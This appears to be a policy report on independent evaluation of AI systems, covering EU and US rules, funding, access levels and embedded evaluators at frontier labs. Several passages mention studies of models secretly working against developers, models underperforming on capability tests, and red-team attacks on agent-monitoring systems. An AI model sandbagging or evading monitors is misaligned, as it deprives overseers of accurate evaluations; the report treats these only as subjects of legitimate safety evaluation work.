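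The rule is weaker for internal use. A signatory to the Code must complete the full assessment, including the part for outside evaluators, before it places a model on the market. Earlier in development, it can run lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, without outside evaluators. If these tests raise concerns, it must look more closely. But a research agent running on an unreleased model could work inside the company for months before the Code required anyone outside it to examine the model.

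### The EU's rule for high-risk uses

For AI systems, the Act places most duties on the provider. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a credit tool on a licensed model is normally the provider of that tool. If the bank buys the finished product from a software company, the software company is the provider.

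A system can count as high-risk because of the product it belongs to. This applies if the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law already requires a third party to assess that product. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives laws on toys and medical devices as examples.

A system can also count as high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A listed system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

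In ordinary use, the coding assistant, the airline's agent and the research agent are not on the list, but the bank's tool may be. Annex III includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. If the tool assesses a person who wants a mortgage, it is on the list, and the exception would be hard to claim because the tool recommends an answer to the question the bank has to decide. A tool that assesses a limited company for a loan falls outside this entry, even though the company's owner and staff may depend on the money.

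#### Which uses need an outside assessor?

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems in seven of the Act's eight Annex III areas. They do not need a notified body, an organisation that an authority has designated to check products against EU law. So an employer's screening tool, an exam-marking system and a consumer credit score can all be high-risk without any outsider having to assess them.

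The exception is biometrics. Statewatch's *Annex I*, a civil-liberties group's copy of the list, includes systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits, or recognise emotions. It excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. The airline's text chat does none of these things, but a telephone version that analysed callers' voices for anger might bring the airline under this heading.

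Even a biometric system does not always need a notified body. A provider that has fully applied the official technical standards can choose to assess itself instead, however serious the consequences of an error. It must use a notified body if the standards and their official substitutes do not exist, or if it has applied them only in part. It must also use one for any part of a standard that the EU has published with a restriction. Until the standards exist, providers of biometric systems have less freedom to assess themselves.

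For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure set by the law for that product. An AI system that sets the dose in an insulin pump would normally go to a notified body as part of a medical device. On a plain reading, a coding assistant that helped engineers write the pump's ordinary software would not, because it is not part of the pump.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified when manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI can avoid a third-party assessment. Some product laws allow this if the manufacturer applies the official standards. If the product has a high-risk AI component, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies standards, or official substitutes, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Including such a component does not by itself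 oblige the manufacturer to choose a third-party assessment.

The Omnibus also lists the kinds of AI system for which an assessment body can seek designation. The list includes only the three biometric uses from Annex III, which confirms that notified bodies have no role in the other seven areas. The Commission can change this if self-assessment works badly and notified bodies have enough staff.

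#### What each assessor does

*Annex VI* of the Act sets out the self-assessment. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the legal requirements, examines its own technical documents to see whether the AI system complies, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match those documents. A careful bank might learn a lot from this, but if it overlooks a group of applicants whose accounts the tool misreads, nobody else has to look for them.

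A notified body has much more power. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality system and the technical documents and, where necessary, gets full access to the provider's training and testing data. It can demand more tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out suitable tests itself. It can inspect the trained model and its parameters only when every other reasonable method has failed. If the system complies, the body issues a certificate and then audits the provider periodically. Bigger changes to the system need its approval.

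The provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, which makes the assessment less independent than the body's official title suggests. The provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another body, which makes it harder to try several bodies for a favourable answer. The European Parliament and Council changed the arrangement for companies that build both the model and the system. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission now appoints the notified body to act on its behalf, although the provider still pays. Because regulated products are excluded and most Annex III systems are self-assessed, the change will mainly affect biometric systems.

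Outsiders can also get involved after launch. When the same company develops the model and provides the system, the AI Office can order access, inspect premises and appoint independent experts and auditors. These powers give the company some reason to assess itself honestly, but they do less to help people the system harms before anyone becomes suspicious.

#### When the rules apply

Nobody has to carry out these assessments of high-risk systems yet. The whole Act was due to apply by August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. They did not postpone the assessment procedure itself, but there is nothing to assess until the requirements apply.

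If a bank puts its tool into service before 2 December 2027, the requirements apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A bank might replace the underlying model several times and call each replacement routine maintenance, so the rule's effect will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

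The Omnibus also addresses the information providers need from their suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs in order to comply. Breaking this duty can now lead to a fine. The agreement should better inform the bank's self-assessment, though it does not add an independent evaluator.

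### The United States: compulsory for developers, voluntary for uses

Kalkar and colleagues compare the American laws and bills on independent verification organisations (IVOs) as they stood in October 2026. The table shows five of the measures.

| Measure | Who or what gets evaluated | Level | Risks | Is evaluation compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | Large frontier developers | Model | Catastrophic | Yes, every year from 2028 |
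| California SB 813 (enacted September 2026) | No company in particular; the state designates IVOs | Mainly model, some systems | Safety and other risks | No |
| California AB 1405 (enacted September 2026) | No company in particular; AI auditors must register by 2029 | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted May 2026) | AI systems whose companies volunteer | System | Risks and harms that the state defines | No |
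| FRONTIER AI Act (introduced in Congress, July 2026) | Very large frontier developers | Model | Catastrophic | Yes, every six months, if it passes |

Illinois is the only state in the comparison that requires companies to accept an outside evaluation. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law names no authority to designate them. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the Department of Commerce would license the evaluators. The difference could matter, because a state that lets developers choose their auditors has to rely on the definition of "financially independent" to keep those auditors impartial.

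California regulates evaluators but does not require developers or deployers to use them. Organisations that seek IVO status must be designated by 2028, which requires showing the state's Government Operations Agency that they have expertise, independence and documented methods. If the airline wanted an evaluation of its support agent, the scheme would help it find a credible evaluator, but it could ignore the scheme if it did not want one.

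Connecticut's pilot comes closest to evaluating uses. The state can select up to five IVOs to assess systems against standards it sets, and a company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The airline might therefore volunteer, hoping that verification would help it if a passenger sued over a wrong answer. This incentive appeals most to companies that expect both to pass and to be sued. The bank may have less reason to volunteer, because loan applicants who never learn that it used a tool are unlikely to sue over it.

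Other proposals are further from taking effect. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for IVOs that choose which risks to assess. Under a federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, licensed IVOs would audit frontier models twice a year. The draft would override some state AI laws and protect those IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection might persuade more evaluators to take on risky work, but it would also remove one penalty for doing the work badly.

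In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, so it applies to the companies that signed it, not to the airlines and banks that use their models. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break a public promise but no law. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories.

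### Countries that host no frontier developer

Most governments cannot send an auditor to a frontier developer's head office because no frontier developer is based in their country. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined how these jurisdictions, including the EU, govern general-purpose AI. They looked for provisions on systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibited practices, and serious incident reporting.

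Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas, and eleven have provisions in all four. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and only five jurisdictions have more than one provision in every area. The researchers found no binding duty outside the EU for a model developer to evaluate anything, whether through its own staff or through outsiders. Several governments have set up bodies that can evaluate models, but almost none has the power to act on its findings.

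Where binding duties exist, they mostly fall on deployers, purchasers, online platforms and firms that already have a supervisor. In many of these places, the bank would therefore be more likely than the model's developer to face some legal duty. That duty might not require an outside evaluator, since a duty to report incidents, for example, involves no evaluation in advance.

The study is a draft, and its figures are as of 30 July 2026. Counting provisions gives minor and major ones equal weight, so the 22% is better evidence that governments prefer soft law than of how much protection people have.

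Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether these countries could benefit from evaluations that the EU requires. Christoph argues that AI companies can comply with EU law for European customers alone, at little extra cost, by using the same model everywhere and supplying the full documentation only in Europe. Iradukunda argues that the Code of Practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that the cost of a separate model for each market makes the Code a global baseline for the developers that sign it.

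Both could be right about outside evaluation. If an evaluator finds a flaw and the developer fixes the model, customers in Brazil or Kenya benefit along with those in Germany. But they may never see the report, which would make it hard for a Brazilian bank to use the evaluation. A correction to one European bank's tool, such as a better way of reading German tax returns, would not reach the Brazilian bank.

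Leicht thinks that countries without a frontier developer should focus on how people deploy AI, because they have little power over how American companies develop it. If he is right, the most useful evaluators there would be people who can test a credit tool in the local language against local accounts.

### Objections to compulsory evaluation

Developers worry about their secrets, because an outside evaluator who can examine an unreleased model gives thieves and competitors another way to reach it. Kalkar and colleagues consider this concern legitimate and propose security checks on evaluators, enforceable confidentiality agreements, and controlled environments that restrict copying. An evaluator that mishandled the information could lose its licence. A company that wanted to withhold requested evidence could offer an alternative, but a neutral arbitrator would make the final decision.

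EU law contains a similar compromise. A notified body can examine a model's parameters only as a last resort and subject to trade secret law. This protects developers, but the assessor may have to finish most of its work before it can look inside the model. If a defect is visible only in the parameters, the assessor will find it late or issue a certificate without finding it.

A separate objection concerns cost and readiness. The European Parliament and Council explained the 2026 delay partly by saying that technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Both reasons make sense for biometric systems, but a shortage of notified bodies is a poor reason to wait in the case of the bank's tool, because no notified body would assess it. The missing standards are a better reason, since a bank can't easily check its tool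 against requirements that nobody has yet put into technical terms.

Because qualified evaluators are scarce, a law that took effect immediately might produce hurried audits by unqualified people. Illinois has allowed until 2028, and a known date gives universities and audit firms a reason to train staff. Voluntary schemes make demand less certain, so they may do less to end the shortage, which critics cite as a reason to keep evaluation voluntary.

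Others fear that compulsory evaluation would slow AI development. In a Quinnipiac poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for developers even if this slowed development. The poll does not show how long the delay would be or whether the standards would prevent much harm.

Companies can also accept evaluation but try to limit what the government can do with the results. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic floated a draft bill to Congress under which the government would act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to involve an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A high bar may be justified for drastic action, such as stopping a release. But if the government can't take any lesser action, the developer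 could lawfully carry on as before even if an evaluator found serious faults in its model.

### What the four deployments would have to do

The table assumes that the common model has systemic risk under EU law, and that its developer has signed the Code of Practice and is large enough to be covered by the American laws on frontier companies. It leaves out laws that are not specific to AI, including those on financial supervision.

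| Regime | (a) Coding assistant | (b) Airline support agent | (c) Bank credit tool | (d) Internal research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outsiders test the model for systemic risks, unless an exemption applies; the software firm owes nothing | Same test of the model; the airline owes nothing | Same test of the model; the bank owes nothing | Same test if the agent uses the released model; an unreleased model may get only the developer's own lighter tests |
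| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | None in ordinary use | None for text chat; possibly a notified body if it reads emotions from callers' voices | Self-assessment if it judges people's credit; none under that entry if it judges only companies | None in ordinary use |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Yearly audit of the developer, not of the software firm | Yearly audit of the developer, not of the airline | Yearly audit of the developer, not of the bank | Yearly audit of the developer for catastrophic risks, which may or may not examine the agent |
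| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No evaluation required | No evaluation required | No evaluation required | No evaluation required |
| Connecticut pilot | Voluntary | Voluntary, with possible help in a lawsuit | Voluntary, with possible help in a lawsuit | Voluntary, if the pilot accepts internal systems |
| FRONTIER AI Act, if it passes | Assessment of the developer every six months | Assessment of the developer every six months | Assessment of the developer every six months | Assessment of the developer every six months; coverage of the agent is uncertain |
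| White House Accord | Voluntary promises by the developer, if it signed | Voluntary promises by the developer, if it signed | Voluntary promises by the developer, if it signed | Voluntary promises by the developer, if it signed |

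## How much access and independence can an outside evaluator get?

A contract between the evaluator and the company usually determines what the evaluator may see and publish, even where a law requires the evaluation. Signing one gives an evaluator more access in exchange for restrictions. Evaluators without a contract can publish freely but can test only what any customer can reach.

In June 2026, for example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI let it query the finished model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team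 had to approve METR's post about the results. METR disclosed both conditions in the post.

### What outsiders test now

Few outside evaluators get as much access and independence as METR did. Brundage and colleagues find that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers grant more access, they negotiate each contract separately, rarely publish its terms, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

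The leading developers can nonetheless name several outside testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said that assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final candidates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with various external testers. These sources are better evidence of who took part than of how much the testers could see.

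In a 2025 study of who evaluates AI's social impacts, Reuel and colleagues found gaps that outsiders cannot fill alone. Kalkar and colleagues cite the study to show that some facts can come only from developers, such as where the training data came from, how developers treat their workers and how a model affects the environment. Developers report these facts sparsely. Adan and colleagues cite the study to show that evaluators from the Global South are consistently underrepresented.

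*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is plenty of research on AI in employment and welfare services but comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed systems. One German study, for instance, used real administrative data to evaluate models that no agency had deployed.

### The parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others. The main questions are who selects the evaluator, who pays it, who sets the scope, who controls publication, and what ties its staff have.

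A company that selects its own evaluator can select a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues point to the agencies that rated securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and the ratings stopped reflecting the risk. AI companies have fewer evaluators to choose from, which makes shopping around harder. But each evaluator has fewer possible clients, so it has more to lose by annoying one. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate body assign the evaluator. The company could object if the evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but it could not choose the replacement.

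Even an evaluator whom the company neither selects nor pays may see only a small part of its work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, and to be able to widen the scope when problems appear. This creates some risk that evaluators will keep searching until they find a problem. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body check that each request for information is proportionate, and that the report separate planned tests from later exploration.

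Kalkar and colleagues propose reporting evaluation results in different amounts of detail to different readers. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. When an evaluation covers both a developer and a deployer, each would get the findings about its own system but not the other's secrets. Standard-setters and policymakers would get anonymous findings from many evaluations. The public would be told the evaluation boundary, the overall result and the limitations. A rejected loan applicant would learn whether the bank's tool had passed, but perhaps not how often it misreads accounts like theirs.

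Staff ties are harder to deal with. Kalkar and colleagues cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found that evaluators and developers' employees often share friends, professional networks and beliefs about which AI risks matter. An honest evaluator can then overlook the same problem as the developer. Some remedies are straightforward, such as having evaluators stand aside if they or their close family own shares in the company. Evaluation firms also should not sell advice to the companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues add a waiting period for people who move between the industry and auditing. These remedies don't address shared beliefs, which Kalkar and colleagues say need more research. Staff ties also have a benefit, since someone who has trained large models knows better where to look for faults.

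Adan and colleagues add a practical condition, that evaluators control the computers, data, funding and model access their tests require. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test but did not control these resources never achieved more than partial independence. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which requires the ability to run and repeat tests. The finding is still a useful warning about "free" access. They count computing credits from a provider as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them, whereas a philanthropic grant gives the evaluator control for as long as it lasts.

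### Who should pay?

Developers pay for much of today's outside evaluation, at least when they commission it. This is fair in that they create the risk and profit from the product, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient.

A deployer has more reason to hire a strict evaluator before it adopts an AI system than after. A bank that has not yet bought a credit tool wants to know whether it works. Once the bank has made loans with the tool, a bad report could bring lawsuits.

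Regulators can order a review without paying for it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person" to examine a financial firm, and the firm pays whether it or the regulator appoints the reviewer. Government money does not guarantee good access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

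Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't need payment from the companies they evaluate, but people may still doubt their independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donors can also lose interest, and they tend to fund work on the risks that worry them.

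Kalkar and colleagues favour a pooled fund. The law would require companies to pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale. A separately governed administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them as they completed agreed stages of the work, with no extra for a favourable result or a longer list of failures. It would reserve some money for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Frontier developers would pay first, and companies that use their models would join as the market grew.

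One of their precedents is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which collects compulsory fees from American companies. This precedent supports only part of the proposal, because the fees fund oversight of the auditors, whom companies still hire and pay themselves. Another is the fee drug companies pay towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. That agency can keep a drug off the market if the evidence is poor, a power the proposed AI evaluators would lack.

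A voluntary fund would be easier to start, but its funders could more easily let it run out of money. For example, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years of work by its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content decisions. Meta cannot take the money back, but the Board depends on Meta to add more.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that creates the risk bears the cost | The evaluator may soften findings to win more work |
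| Deployer | The evaluator can test the actual use, and a buyer wants an honest answer | After launch, the deployer also wants a good report; small firms may not afford it |
| Regulator or government | The company does not control the budget | Public money may be short, and access may still depend on the developer |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator needs no money from the industry | Donors choose the priorities and can leave; personal ties may remain |
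| Compulsory pooled fund | Companies pay without choosing their evaluator | It needs a new law and a trustworthy administrator |

### How much of the model can the evaluator see?

Charnock and Tlaie's team separate three things that people often lump together as "access": what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. They combine these into three levels:

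- **AL1** gives black-box access and minimal information. The evaluator sends the model questions and reads its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. This may suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- **AL2** gives grey-box access and substantial information. The evaluator sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. This may suit a model with significantly greater abilities than the last one.
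- **AL3** gives white-box access and comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine the model's internal calculations in full and train it further. This may suit a model with a very large jump in abilities, or one whose release depends on the evaluation.

Deeper access mainly helps evaluators avoid false reassurance. A model that fails a test of hacking skill may be unable to hack, or may have refused or underperformed. An evaluator with only the final answers cannot easily tell which. Reading the chain of thought helps, and studying the model's internal calculations can make adversarial testing more effective. More time also helps, because evaluators can repair a faulty test and run it again.

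The main drawback of greater access is the security risk. An outsider who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out the model's size and design, and someone who evaluates several developers could carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with restricted interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, as companies in other industries do. Some of the more ambitious tools for protecting privacy are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

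The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but it does not define these terms. Charnock and colleagues proposed AL1, AL2 and AL3 to fill that gap, and they believe the levels correspond to the three phrases in that order. This interpretation has no official status. Because the Code does not specify when each standard applies, a developer could argue that AL1 is enough where its evaluator would want AL3.

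The levels also apply only to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Someone testing the airline's support agent will learn more from the refund policy and a month of payment records than from the model's internal calculations.

### How sure can the evaluator be, and what does it cost?

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support. Each level includes the access given at the level below. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

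| Level | Length | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated testing; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
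| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; safety documents; samples of training logs; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; the right to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |
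| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in trusted encryption | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they cannot see. They might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This gives little evidence about the developer's other systems, such as its internal research agent. At AAL-2, they might report that they repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its rules for release. They would also check that the deployed system is the one they tested.

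In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They wanted every frontier developer to start there, and the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

Higher levels require more independence. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods, published terms and auditors who do not depend on a single client for their income. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. A developer that pays its auditors directly therefore cannot get an AAL-3 audit, however much access it gives them.

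Readers also need to check what an evaluator means by labels such as "black-box" and "grey-box". Brundage and colleagues include information about next-word probabilities in the "black-box" access of AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box. Two evaluators with the same access could therefore describe it differently.

#### What the costs mean for a small deployer

A small lender that used the common model to assess 1,000 business loan applications a year would pay $300 to $600 per application for one engagement at AAL-1 prices. Kalkar and colleagues cite a pace of about one model release every two months. Commissioning a new evaluation for each of the developer's releases at that pace would cost the lender $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year. A large bank could spread the cost over far more loans, so compulsory audits at these prices would favour large banks.

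Brundage and colleagues' figures are for audits of frontier developers, which look for things like help with cyberattacks. The lender needs only to know whether the tool reads accounts correctly and whether its analysts catch the tool's mistakes. A smaller team could test both on past applications, and might not need to repeat the full test after every update. There is no good public estimate of what such a test would cost.

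The lender still cannot rule out a hidden flaw in the model's training, but it makes little sense for a thousand lenders to each pay an evaluator to look for the same flaw. The developer could pay for one audit of the shared model and give each customer the findings it needs, while each lender pays for tests of how it uses the model. A pooled fund could help pay for both the audit and the tests.

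### What a customer's evaluator often cannot see

The airline can give an evaluator its chat logs, refund records and complaints, but probably not the developer's information, such as what changed in the latest version of the model. The developer does not know which refunds the airline should have paid. The bank's evaluator also faces information split between the bank and the developer. An evaluator of the research agent needs only one company's permission, but that company can block all access by refusing.

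An evaluator with official standing can also struggle to get data. Kalkar and colleagues recount a case that Escher, Banovic and Green describe, in which Michigan's Office of the Auditor General asked the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency for data about its algorithmic system. The agency relied on outside developers from FAST Enterprises to answer such requests, and it failed to provide credible, complete and timely data. The auditor was independent in that the agency had neither hired it nor set the scope, but the lack of adequate data still impeded the audits that followed.

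The agency was responsible for the system but needed its supplier's help to explain the system to an auditor. A deployer can avoid some of this trouble by securing the right to its own records, in a usable form, before it signs a contract.

*Applied and Filtered* draws on five years of real decisions from a deployed public employment system, which let outside researchers compare how the system treated different groups at each stage of recruitment and over time. Downstream records like these can reveal that a group fares worse, but finding the cause may require information about how the developer built the system.

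Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring developers to share upstream information with the evaluators of their customers' systems, subject to minimum security standards. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on those models, but these companies are not independent evaluators.

They would also let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a proper result. Otherwise, an evaluator might pass a system because the company had shown them too little to find anything wrong. The report would list what passed, what failed and what nobody could assess. This would work well against a developer that withholds its own records, but it would be harsher on the airline, which might get an inconclusive report because a much larger supplier refused to cooperate. The duty to share therefore has to fall on the developer as well.

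### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Developers cannot easily share everything an evaluator needs outside the company. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for putting independent evaluators inside the developer, with access like that of an employee who does similar work. The evaluators could use internal systems, read internal documents and question staff. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

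This arrangement sharpens the conflict between access and independence, because evaluators who work on the developer's premises and equipment see more but also depend on its goodwill every day. The proposal therefore includes protections. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board or a similar body.

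Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding will make it normal to evaluate AI on developers' terms and around their questions. The worry is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on the deployment. An outside evaluator can hardly examine the research agent's real permissions without being embedded at the developer. For the airline or the bank, an embedded evaluator would answer only a small part of the question, and the money spent on embedding would not be available for testing refunds or loans.

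#### Early trials and the September pledges

METR tried the first such arrangement at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring agents. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, then conducted a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported the terms. Each group sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers and lent them devices that had to stay on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose that anything had been removed.

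On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. Six days later, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's and says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

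Anthropic selects and pays Accenture. It says it is funding the work directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will work with other developers. Having several clients should make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic.

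On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. According to The Straits Times, they said that frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings. A developer could still pay an evaluator directly under these conditions. Accenture may find the condition on other business harder to meet, because it earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI. Anthropic presents that experience as an advantage, and it may help Accenture judge how customers use a model.

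A month later, Anthropic said it would provide enough access to evaluate risks meaningfully. Kalkar and colleagues call this vague because Anthropic did not say who decides how much access is enough.

#### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo will publish two reports.
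- METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. It can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027.
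- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. It will also publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to checking OpenAI's claims. Its commercial position also matters, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have turned down the offer.

OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it fulfils the company's commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi welcomes the work but argues it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That criticism seems right on the published terms, because an employee with comparable duties would not normally have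 to negotiate over each set of records.

Apollo's publication terms, however, are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

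#### The October dismissals

Access to staff is useful only if they feel able to speak. On 8 October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the previous week, published a letter to the company's safety leadership. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

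Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for that investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job, and believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

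OpenAI rejects this account. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company said publicly that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement, reported by the Wall Street Journal, that the three had mishandled information outside established procedures. OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. It has not published the details. It says it agrees with the letter's recommendations and remains committed to third-party evaluators.

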